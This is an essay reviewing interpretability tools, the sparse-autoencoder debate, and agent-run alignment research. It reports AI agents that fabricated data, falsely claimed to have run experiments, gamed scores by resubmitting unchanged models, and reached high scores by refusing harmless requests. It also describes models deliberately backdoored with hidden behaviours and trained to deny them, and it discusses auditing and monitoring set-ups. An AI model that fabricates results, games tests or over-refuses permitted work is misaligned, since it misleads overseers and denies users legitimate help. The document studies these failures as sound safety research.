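For years, TransformerLens supported only models that its developers had rewritten by hand to fit the library's own version of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. This let the same analysis code work on every supported model. But Larson (2026), who now maintains the library, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support lagged behind the field and requests for particular models piled up. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps each model's original code and attaches hooks to it through a small adapter. It supports 48 model designs and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

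Some models are still awkward to use. The new system does not yet support the old options for splitting a model across several chips, as large models require, and Larson calls its support for designs other than transformers rough. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that the older system, which TransformerLens is phasing out, makes larger numerical errors on mixture-of-experts models. These models send each word through only a few of their many sub-networks, so a tiny error can send a word to a different one.

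The range of models that interpretability researchers could easily study has depended partly on the time of one or two programmers. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a grant request for the system behind TransformerLens 3.0, included $10,000 for the previous maintainer, who later had to step back.

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes another approach, the nnsight library, which works directly on a model's existing code and so needs no adapter for each design. However, developers name and arrange the parts of their models differently, so analysis code written for one model may need changes for the next. Its companion service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), has funding from the US National Science Foundation and runs large models on shared servers. A researcher writes the hooks on a laptop and NDIF applies them remotely, so the researcher doesn't need to own the hardware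 if NDIF hosts the model.

All these tools need a model's parameters, so they work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not on the closed models that companies sell access to.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they cost

Saved activations are hard to interpret because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One popular explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units by using a direction for each concept, meaning a particular combination of many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network meant to recover those directions.

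It takes an activation x, which is a list of n numbers, and turns it into a much longer list f(x) in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the grids W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. Researchers call the entries of f(x) latents, and each has its own direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The function σ keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. In the version that Google DeepMind uses, training adjusts everything to minimise

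L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the rebuilt activation and ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of latents that are not zero. The constant λ sets the price of each latent. Suppose that two latents can rebuild an activation with a squared error of 1.0 and five can do it with an error of 0.4. If λ is 0.3, the losses are 1.6 and 1.9, so training favours the two. If λ is 0.1, they are 1.2 and 0.9, and it favours the five.

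Researchers hope that a short list of active latents will also be understandable to people, but this formula doesn't measure that. They check afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each latent, and usually have a language model write a label such as "baseball" or "legal disclaimers".

Training SAEs is a lot of work because researchers have to run the model on a very large amount of text, train an SAE on the activations from each layer of interest, try several values of λ and label thousands of latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that a comprehensive set of SAEs still takes more resources than simpler techniques such as linear probes. A linear probe is a basic classifier that a researcher can train in minutes on activations from labelled examples.

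Google DeepMind has done this set-up work for everyone who studies Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. It released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the newer release covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions. Every layer of all ten models has twelve SAEs, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two sizes and two levels of sparsity.

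Other tools make these SAEs easy to use. SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs, loads one with a single command, as the instructions on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page show. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up latents and their labels without writing code. Its *gemma-3-12b* page, for one of the middle-sized Gemma models, also offers tools for steering, which means changing latents while the model writes.

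Circuit-tracer is a library for drawing graphs of how latents in earlier layers influence those in later ones. It needs transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate part of the model's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer. Transcoders that span all layers at once suit these graphs well, but it has them only for the two smallest models, because the computation needed to train them rises steeply with the number of layers. Google DeepMind also warns that drawing graphs for large models can take a lot of computation.

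A student can therefore test an idea about SAEs in a day on a Gemma model. Someone who wants to try a different way of breaking up activations, or to use SAEs on a model that has no ready-made ones, must first train and label the components. In the trial-count model, the first project needs almost no set-up, while the second may use up most of its budget before the first trial.

### Did sparse autoencoders win a software lottery?

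SAEs quickly became popular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Hooker, write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two influential papers applied SAEs to language models in 2023, and that by mid-2024 they worked on models with billions of parameters. McDougall and colleagues justified Gemma Scope 2 by citing a "surge" of work using SAEs to study how models behave.

Nobody seems to have measured the surge or counted which models and methods dominate interpretability papers, so there are only hints. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes GPT-2 Small as extensively studied and much less capable than the other models it tests, and says Qwen-2.5, a good model for its size, had received little attention. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication of an earlier study, reports that the original used the TransformerLens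 versions of GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, the chapter on extracting features has about fifteen pages on SAEs and their relatives, two on alternatives such as principal component analysis, and three on models designed to be readable from the start, such as weight-sparse transformers. Page counts are a poor measure, though, because much of the SAE material is about their failures.

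Literature reviews don't solve this problem either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) selected papers using criteria that name SAEs, transcoders and steering vectors, so a tally of those papers would partly reflect the criteria. A better test would use the release of TransformerLens 3.0, when thousands of models became easy to study at the same time. If tools steer researchers, the number of papers on the newly supported models should grow faster than the number on models the library already covered. Murray and colleagues applied the same logic to engineered mice.

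SAEs gave disappointing results when researchers compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025) remarked that there had been surprisingly few negative results, and that the encouraging studies had each looked at a single example in detail. The team tested whether classifiers built on SAE latents could beat ordinary ones. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being fooled several times by results that favoured SAEs but vanished when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

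*AxBench* (2025) tested methods for steering a model to include a given concept in its answers. To steer with an SAE, researchers fix one latent, such as the one for baseball, at a high value and rebuild the activation. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and a zero on any of these makes the total score zero. Asking the model to mention the concept worked much better than steering with SAEs, as did several other simple methods.

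Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* did not test SAEs fairly. It used SAEs that already had labels on Neuronpedia. These SAEs were not very sparse, and a language model had written their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled Gemma Scope latents themselves, by checking which ones activated on Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with a topic. With these labels, SAEs came close to a standard fine-tuning method on the benchmark, although they still did worse than prompting. Because their method kept only the latents that best matched a tag, the result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a researcher needs.

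The benchmark used labels that were already available, and this convenience seems to have hurt SAEs, whose poor result was partly due to those labels. The same stock of ready-made components also let Jørgensen and Hansen rebut the result with little compute. They first wrote their code on a consumer graphics card, and most of their experiments would fit on a single server within a day.

The most influential negative result came from a team that had invested heavily in SAEs, the Google DeepMind group behind Gemma Scope. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 other examples, which came from different datasets and used new jailbreaks (wording tricks that get a model to comply). The team expected SAEs to do well on this test because a classifier that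 looks at only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

On the new data, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used a single SAE latent did worse. Those that used five or more latents nearly matched the probe on familiar data but did worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

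SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the most useful latents was for question marks, which led the team to notice that the harmless examples contained questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. Correcting the data also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field was probably "somewhat over invested" in SAEs and gave fundamental research on them a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring strange behaviour, and advised people who kept working on them to spend much less effort repeatedly tweaking methods to improve the trade-off between sparsity and error in the loss function.

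Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give another reason not to trust that trade-off. They trained SAEs on artificial data made from known features. In the conference version of the paper, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction score would have thought the SAEs were working. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but this check is possible only on artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

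Researchers disagree about what the negative results mean. In a discussion of the DeepMind report, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the experiment provided little evidence about how well SAEs break up activations. He doesn't consider most linear probes to be interpretability methods, and thinks that when a non-interpretability method wins, that counts against interpretability in general for the task. He sees much of interpretability's value in cases where researchers can't collect the data to train a probe, for instance to separate what a model believes from what it expects a person to want to hear. The DeepMind team replied that they had changed their minds because several attempts at practical tasks had failed, not because of one experiment. They argued that if SAEs were as good as people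 hoped, good uses should have been easier to find.

There is a strong case that the field simply tested an idea and corrected itself. The idea was plausible and would have been very valuable if it had worked. Within about two years of the first papers on language models, researchers had compared SAEs with strong alternatives, and one of the leading teams had published results against its own work, whereas neural networks waited decades for a fair trial. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, concludes in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers need objective tasks because they can very easily fool themselves. The ready-made SAEs also sped up the correction, since critics could download the same ones as enthusiasts.

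Low cost also does little to explain why SAEs first became popular, since linear probes and simple steering methods already existed and were far cheaper. Laboratories paid for SAEs because they believed in them, much as believers in logic had built up LISP. Hooker's software lottery describes ideas that win because they are easy to try, and SAEs were expensive to try until someone had spent the money.

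The lottery is a better explanation for what has happened since. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, as its announcement mentions. The team had good reasons for the release, since SAEs are still useful for exploration and the work could help other people. But a newcomer now finds SAEs for every layer of ten models, with a website and tutorials, and nothing comparable for the alternatives. Experts now think less of SAEs, but SAEs have also become easier to use. Without a count of papers, we can't tell which of these changes has more influence on what people study.

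### What agents do with these tools

Agents start with these same tools. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, researchers can test many claims by changing the model and seeing what happens, and plenty of toolkits exist. The toolkits make interpretability a practical place for agents to start, but they aren't evidence that alignment needs agents most in this area.

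The best evidence on whether the tools help agents comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team made 56 versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or secretly hardcoding the answers to programming tests. They taught some models their behaviour with example conversations and others with invented documents describing it. They also trained every model, by one of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

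An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then had to work out what was wrong with each target model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of target model and set-up.

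Some of the tools worked only through text. In prefilling, the agent wrote the opening words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target wrote the user's next message, and in text completion it continued raw text with no chat format. In the scaffolded version of each tool, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Other tools, including SAEs that the interpretability company Goodfire had already released for Llama, read or changed activations.

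| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each scaffolded tool uses the same technique as its plain version in the second row, so the second model's help added roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. The interpretability tools helped less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

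SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs, because the latents led it to ask about policy. With scaffolded prefilling, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by giving a tool's output straight to a model and asking it to guess the behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence in this test but did not help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap. The team suggests three causes. First, agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Second, the tools can distract agents. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of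 them used those questions to chase ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Third, agents may have the evidence and still miss the answer. On a model that hardcoded test results, the SAEs showed latents about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These results depend a good deal on the set-up. A stronger agent might need less help, and the team expects the gap to narrow as agents improve. Text completion may have done so well partly because many of the models had learned their behaviour from documents, which are also raw text. Goodfire made its SAEs for the original Llama, so they may have had no latents for some of the behaviours added in the altered versions. The team also says real misalignment may be more spread out in a model than behaviours that were trained in deliberately.

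Even so, the experiment suggests that a library that makes a technique easy for a human to use does not make it useful for an agent. Someone also has to turn the raw output into something the agent can act on, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that this work mattered as much as the underlying technique. They refined their tools on 12 of the models before the main tests, and their SAE and activation tools needed several stages of filtering. This adds to the set-up work, and a developer who compares techniques by how well agents do with them may be comparing how much effort people have put into adapting each one for agents.

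Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, which describes the company's experience of giving interpretability work to agents, recommends letting them work in a notebook, a document that runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory. An agent that writes ordinary scripts has to reload the model after every small mistake, which can take minutes, but in a notebook it can fix one piece and carry on. In the trial-count model, this lowers the run cost of every experiment. Goodfire also found that agents work best with clear, well-documented software, which would favour established libraries over new ones.

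In one test, Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, a model trained on DNA, an SAE for that model, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and example code for loading them. It asked Scribe to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biology. Scribe found a latent that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Human researchers had already reported this latent in a paper on the model. Goodfire had chosen the method, model and data in advance, so Scribe could hardly have returned anything but an SAE latent, although the question was open-ended in one sense and Goodfire calls it extremely open-ended.

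Goodfire's main complaint is that agents are too optimistic. Research agents can't check their work by running tests, as coding agents can. Scribe and similar agents sometimes made up data when a bug blocked them, described a poor classifier as a "meaningful signal", or accepted 100 per cent accuracy that came from a mistake. Goodfire has other agents criticise the work, but says human checking is still the main bottleneck. It also published a set of interpretability tasks for agents, such as finding circuits and analysing linear probes, all taken from existing papers. Developers who use these tasks to improve their agents will be training them on methods that people have already developed.

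A summary of Tan's talk, also titled *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports similar trouble with checking. It describes agents that claimed to have run ablations, experiments that remove part of a model, when their code showed that they had not. Tan's system for evaluating such work checks whether the agent followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same result when rerun and whether the findings extend to new cases. He admits that there is no good way yet to evaluate the agents that do the evaluating.

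Much of the newer work uses agents to label SAE latents. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* started from the explanations that Delphi, an existing labelling library, wrote for 50 latents from a Gemma 2 SAE. The team judged 38 per cent of them bad, for example because they were too broad or described the input when the latent was about the output. The team built an agent that could test its guesses and steer the model, but it scored no higher than Delphi. Human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than either. The scoring may be part of the problem, since experts who could test their explanations did worse than a method whose explanations were often bad.

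*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) goes further, with one loop in which an agent proposes and tests competing explanations and another in which it looks for new features. The experiments also used Gemma 2 models, a natural choice because ready-made SAEs exist for all their layers. Researchers who want to show that an agent works have little reason to choose a model that is harder to study. As a result, we know more about how well agents do on the models with the best tools than on others.

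Some developers now write libraries for agents from the start. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes a toolkit that a coding agent can operate alone, with pipelines for finding which parts of a model cause a behaviour, automatic labelling of SAE latents, and a loop that runs experiments overnight. Seer is a small library that helps researchers set up environments for agents and equip the agents with particular techniques. Both should save agents a lot of wasted effort. But an agent that takes the easiest route with mlxterp will run the analyses that the toolkit's developers chose to include, and the overnight loop lets it keep running them for hours.

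## Benchmarks, datasets and evaluation harnesses: what can be scored gets worked on

An agent that runs experiments overnight needs a way to tell whether each result is better than the last. It usually relies on a benchmark score, so whoever picks the benchmark largely decides which methods the agent keeps. Benchmarks influence human researchers in much the same way.

### How the choice of tests changes the winner

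Dehghani and colleagues measured how the choice of tests affects model rankings on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. Researchers normally rank models by their average score on all eight. The team recalculated the averages for more than 55 models using only some of the tests. Across the 70 possible sets of four tests, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different rankings of the top three.

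Some of this is probably noise. Many of the models were variants of the same design, and when models score almost the same, a small change can reorder them. Averaging also favors models that do fairly well on every test. On the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five individual tests the paper ranks, so someone who needed a model for one particular job would have chosen a different one.

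A benchmark can also favour a whole family of models. Seven of the eight tests in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. That suits transformers, which can relate each word in one piece to each word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tests might have encouraged people to develop convolutional networks for language.

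Researchers are free to ignore a benchmark that doesn't suit their method, but reviewers tend to ask for the usual ones. In one check of papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, every paper reported GLUE scores. This is the kind of feedback Arthur described, since each paper that uses a benchmark gives the next one more reason to use it. A new approach also starts behind, because researchers have had years to collect tricks that raise the scores of existing methods.

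Shared benchmarks have also done a lot of good, as Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge. Research on recommender systems has no agreed set of benchmarks, and they warn that this lets researchers choose tests that suit their own models.

### What a harness makes cheap

To run a benchmark by hand, a researcher has to fetch the questions, send them to a model, collect the answers and mark them. An evaluation harness does all this in a standard way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which the institute develops with the non-profit Meridian Labs, builds every test from three parts:

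- The dataset lists the questions, each with an ideal answer or some guidance for the marker.
- The solver produces the model's answer. It can be a single call to the model, or an agent that uses tools over many turns.
- The scorer marks the answer, either by comparing text or by asking a model to judge.

In one example in the documentation, the question is how to store passwords securely, and the target answer includes "strong hashing algorithms with salt". A simple text comparison would reject a good answer worded differently, so a model grades the answers. By default, the grader is the model being tested, but the researcher can choose another.

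In Inspect, a complete test of short factual questions takes about 20 lines of code. One command runs it, and changing the model's name in that command runs it on another model. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers and comes with over 200 benchmarks. For tests of agents, it starts a sealed container in which the model can run programs, for instance to find a hidden password. Coding agents can install a plugin that teaches them to monitor tests and read the logs.

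In the trial-count model, Inspect reduces the set-up work to almost nothing for any question with a known answer. Researchers can also write their own scorers for other kinds of test. But to score "does this model have good values?", somebody has to decide what a right answer looks like, and a library can't do that.

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, runs on Inspect and lets researchers test some behaviour that has no answer key with little effort. The researcher writes a seed, a few plain-language sentences about the situation or behaviour to test. One model, the auditor, plans a scenario, writes the target model's instructions, speaks as the user, and invents the results when the target tries to use a tool. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

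A researcher who wonders whether a model would hide an accounting error from its employer can use Inspect Petri to find out without building a fake company. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with over 170 seeds, and Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* gives a default limit of 30 turns. Researchers can also control an audit more tightly with seeds that specify which tools the auditor should call at each step, as a technical report from Anthropic describes.

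*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that Petri's absolute scores are unstable but comparisons between models are informative, and that a weak auditor limits what an audit can find. It also reports a test of "concerning", one of Petri's 38 default scales. This scale separated the compared models almost perfectly, the target model accounted for most of the variation in scores, and scores stabilized after about ten repeated runs. Some other scales failed, sometimes because they measure things unrelated to safety.

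A Petri score depends on the audit set-up, including the information given to the auditor, as well as on the model. When *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave auditors an outside codebase, in some cases they drew out less of the behaviour they were looking for. Transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour brought no convincing benefit.

Researchers also tend to drop tests that don't fit their set-up. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 seeds of Petri 2.0 and turned off rollbacks to simplify measurement. It removed 32 seeds, for example because they needed rollbacks, triggered content filters or had no bearing on realism, and then sampled 50 of the remaining 149 to save money. These decisions were reasonable, but they had little to do with which seeds mattered most for safety.

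Petri's basic design has one target, so studying several AI agents working together requires extending it, as *A multi agent extension for Petri* does. Petri also covers many behaviours but none in depth. Anthropic had linked it to Bloom, a tool that examines chosen behaviours more thoroughly, by the time it handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, partly to keep Petri independent of any AI company. Together, these tools make it easy to test for any behaviour that a model will show in a short, simulated conversation and that another model can recognise in the transcript.

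### Ten failures and a score to climb

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) shows most clearly what agents can do with such tools. It used public benchmarks to score each of the ten alignment failures it studied.

| Failure | What the benchmarks score | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | New questions, with repeated pushback |
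| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | Another family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it processes | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Text-based games not used before |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false, under pressure | Other incentives to deceive |
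| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their source |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | A different regulation (the EU's GDPR) |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
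| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Work on each failure began with four "librarian" agents, which read the literature and wrote a shared survey of methods. Five AARs, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. In each round, an AAR went through the same steps:

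1. It read the survey, the leaderboard and its notes from earlier rounds, searched the web, and ranked a few possible methods.
2. It wrote a short paper on its first choice, citing at least five earlier works. The harness froze this paper before any results existed, so the agent couldn't change its reasons afterwards.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, or that trained the target model on text from the AAR or any larger model.
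4. The AAR trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one high-end GPU.
5. A separate program tested the trained model and returned the scores, which the AAR posted to a forum where the other four could read them and copy the code.

The AARs knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The team also chose a held-out benchmark for each failure, and the AARs knew only that some hidden test existed. The AARs proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures.

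For each benchmark, the harness calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

One of the hallucination benchmarks had a baseline of 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.746 would have closed 0.169 of the 0.423 gap to 1, a fraction of 0.4. The AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over the three to five benchmarks for the failure they were working on. The geometric mean of k numbers is the k-th root of their product.

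If a method closes 0.4 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.05 on a third, its score is the cube root of the product, 0.2, whereas the ordinary average would be about 0.28. If the third benchmark stays at its baseline or gets worse, the score is zero. Raising the third fraction from 0.05 to 0.10 lifts the score to 0.25, but adding the same 0.05 to one of the others lifts it only to 0.21. An agent therefore does best by working on its weakest benchmark, and can't win by exploiting one easy test.

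With a geometric mean, a single benchmark that no method could improve would also give every method a score of zero, however much the methods helped on the others. The team ran into a version of this problem in a later experiment that scored ten kinds of behaviour at once. The untrained models already did well on most of them, which left little room to improve, so the team had to change the formula.

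To check that a method preserved general ability, the harness used 300 knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 tests of following instructions. With so few questions, the check could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points, so the winning methods passed. They made the models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The team describes the check as ruling out a collapse.

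### What cannot pass the filter

People chose the benchmarks before the agents began. The team inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate by hand, to check that the labels were right and that the test brought out the failure. Each benchmark also had to differ from the others for the same failure and meet some numerical conditions, which make sense for an experiment that needs clear feedback.

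| Condition | The team's reason | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below 0.9 | The model needs room to improve | Rare failures |
| Baseline above 0.05 | A score near zero may mean that the model lacks the skill to do the task at all | Failures that a model shows almost every time |
| At least 25 scorable samples | Fewer would not separate a real gain from noise | Failures known only from a handful of incidents |
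| About 30 minutes to run | Agents have to test many methods | Failures that appear only during long tasks |

A model that does something dangerous in one of every thousand conversations would score 0.999 on a benchmark for that behaviour, far above the limit of 0.9. The benchmarks in the study averaged about 200 test examples, and a test of that size would have only an 18 per cent chance of catching the failure. In a million conversations, the failure would happen about a thousand times.

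The team could stay within the time limit by running a sample of a long benchmark made up of many short questions. Sampling doesn't help if a single question takes two days, as it might in a test of whether an agent gradually loses sight of its instructions over a long project.

The team also used these conditions to choose the models. For each failure, it looked for models that scored in the right range on every benchmark and picked the one with the most room to improve, so different failures have different target models. This makes the experiment more informative, but the results come from pairs of failures and models that the team selected because progress on them would be easy to see.

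The numerical conditions cannot be applied to other failures, because nobody has written a benchmark for them. The team acknowledges that some failures are too new, or were too minor in weaker models to justify a test, but may become dangerous in more capable models. It writes that agents "have nothing to hill-climb against" in these cases. It suggests training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI will show, and building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a full test. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the ten failures were narrow compared with those in its real products, and gives political bias as an example of what the experiment left out.

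More effort would remove some of this narrowness. A laboratory could pay for larger tests, or deliberately provoke rare behaviour so that it happens often enough to measure, as Petri's auditors try to do. But each of these solutions is itself research, usually done by people, and an agent with this harness will not work on the problem until someone has done it.

### Did the agents learn the tests or fix the failures?

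The study gives good evidence that agents optimizing for several benchmarks at once produced models whose gains extended beyond those benchmarks. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The team then chose the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark and tried it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gain persisted.

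It also ran Petri audits of one, three and five turns. For each failure, the auditor had seed instructions to invent a new scenario, so the audits shared no questions or format with the benchmarks. The AARs' methods improved the models' behavior on almost every failure and at almost every audit length. The audits are the fairest test in the study because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

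There are two reasons to be cautious about how far this result extends. The team required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for. They treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different problems, so a fix for the first need not work on the second. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it means the result concerns new examples of a known problem. Also, one Anthropic model was both auditor and judge, and another was both researcher and monitor. If these models share a blind spot, the audits would not reveal it.

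In the team's most useful check, one group of AARs worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark score to improve. Their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before training.

Then it tried the same thing on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three groups of eight AARs worked on the same model, each group optimising for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69 per cent of the gap on the first benchmark, 24 per cent on the second and 79 per cent on the third. When the team tested the three winning methods on benchmarks the agents hadn't optimised for, the average change was close to zero for each.

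This is a direct demonstration of a benchmark lottery. The three teams had the same goal, model and rules, and each found a method that looked good because of the test it happened to have. The result also supports the main design, because using several benchmarks produced methods that work elsewhere. The researchers conclude that agents should optimize for as many benchmarks as possible. That is easy for jailbreaks, which have plenty, but if a newly discovered failure has only one hastily written test, an agent could report a large improvement that isn't real.

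Scores also became less informative as they rose. For deception and prompt injection, the team ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using a 1-to-10 scale where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
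| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from moving up to the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the top method did no better than an average one, and the bottom method was worse than no training, even though its benchmark score was slightly positive. Raising benchmark scores may stop helping beyond a certain point, or these small models may have been near the limit of what they could learn in half an hour. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations, and the team says that returns might be diminishing at a steady rate. If the first explanation is right, agents spend the later part of a run raising benchmark scores without improving the models' behavior.

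In the experiment that scored ten behaviours together, some of the agents' methods raised the safety score by making the model refuse harmless requests. The team used Petri for scoring because one audit can rate all ten behaviours, while ordinary benchmarks would have needed 30 to 50 separate tests for every attempt. Twelve AARs worked for a week on the model GLM-4-32B. Their best accepted method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the team's harness rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests, a fault found in 69 of the 73 rejected attempts. The team had expected this fault and added a check for it in advance. Without that check, the over-cautious model would have won by a wide margin. The harness would not have caught a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

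The team found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an AAR resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one AAR called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Dehghani and colleagues similarly compare extra access to a test set to buying more lottery tickets. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But the winning score for each failure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which the team says makes it too high even without cheating.

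### The comparison with human researchers

The team recruited people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. These researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

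The headline numbers overstate the agents' lead over the human researchers. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. The human figure is the average of six researchers' ideas, while the agents' figure is what they reached after more than 150 tries. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which probably reflects how hard it is to get a training method right without ever running it.

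That was the largest handicap, because the researchers could not see a result and revise. For this reason, the team doesn't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and it concedes that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas. It takes the result to support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

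The comparison also held the choice of benchmarks fixed. Human starting ideas didn't help the agents, which suggests that they don't need experts to tell them how to raise a given score, but the experiment didn't test whether they need experts to decide which scores are worth raising.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and who chooses the direction

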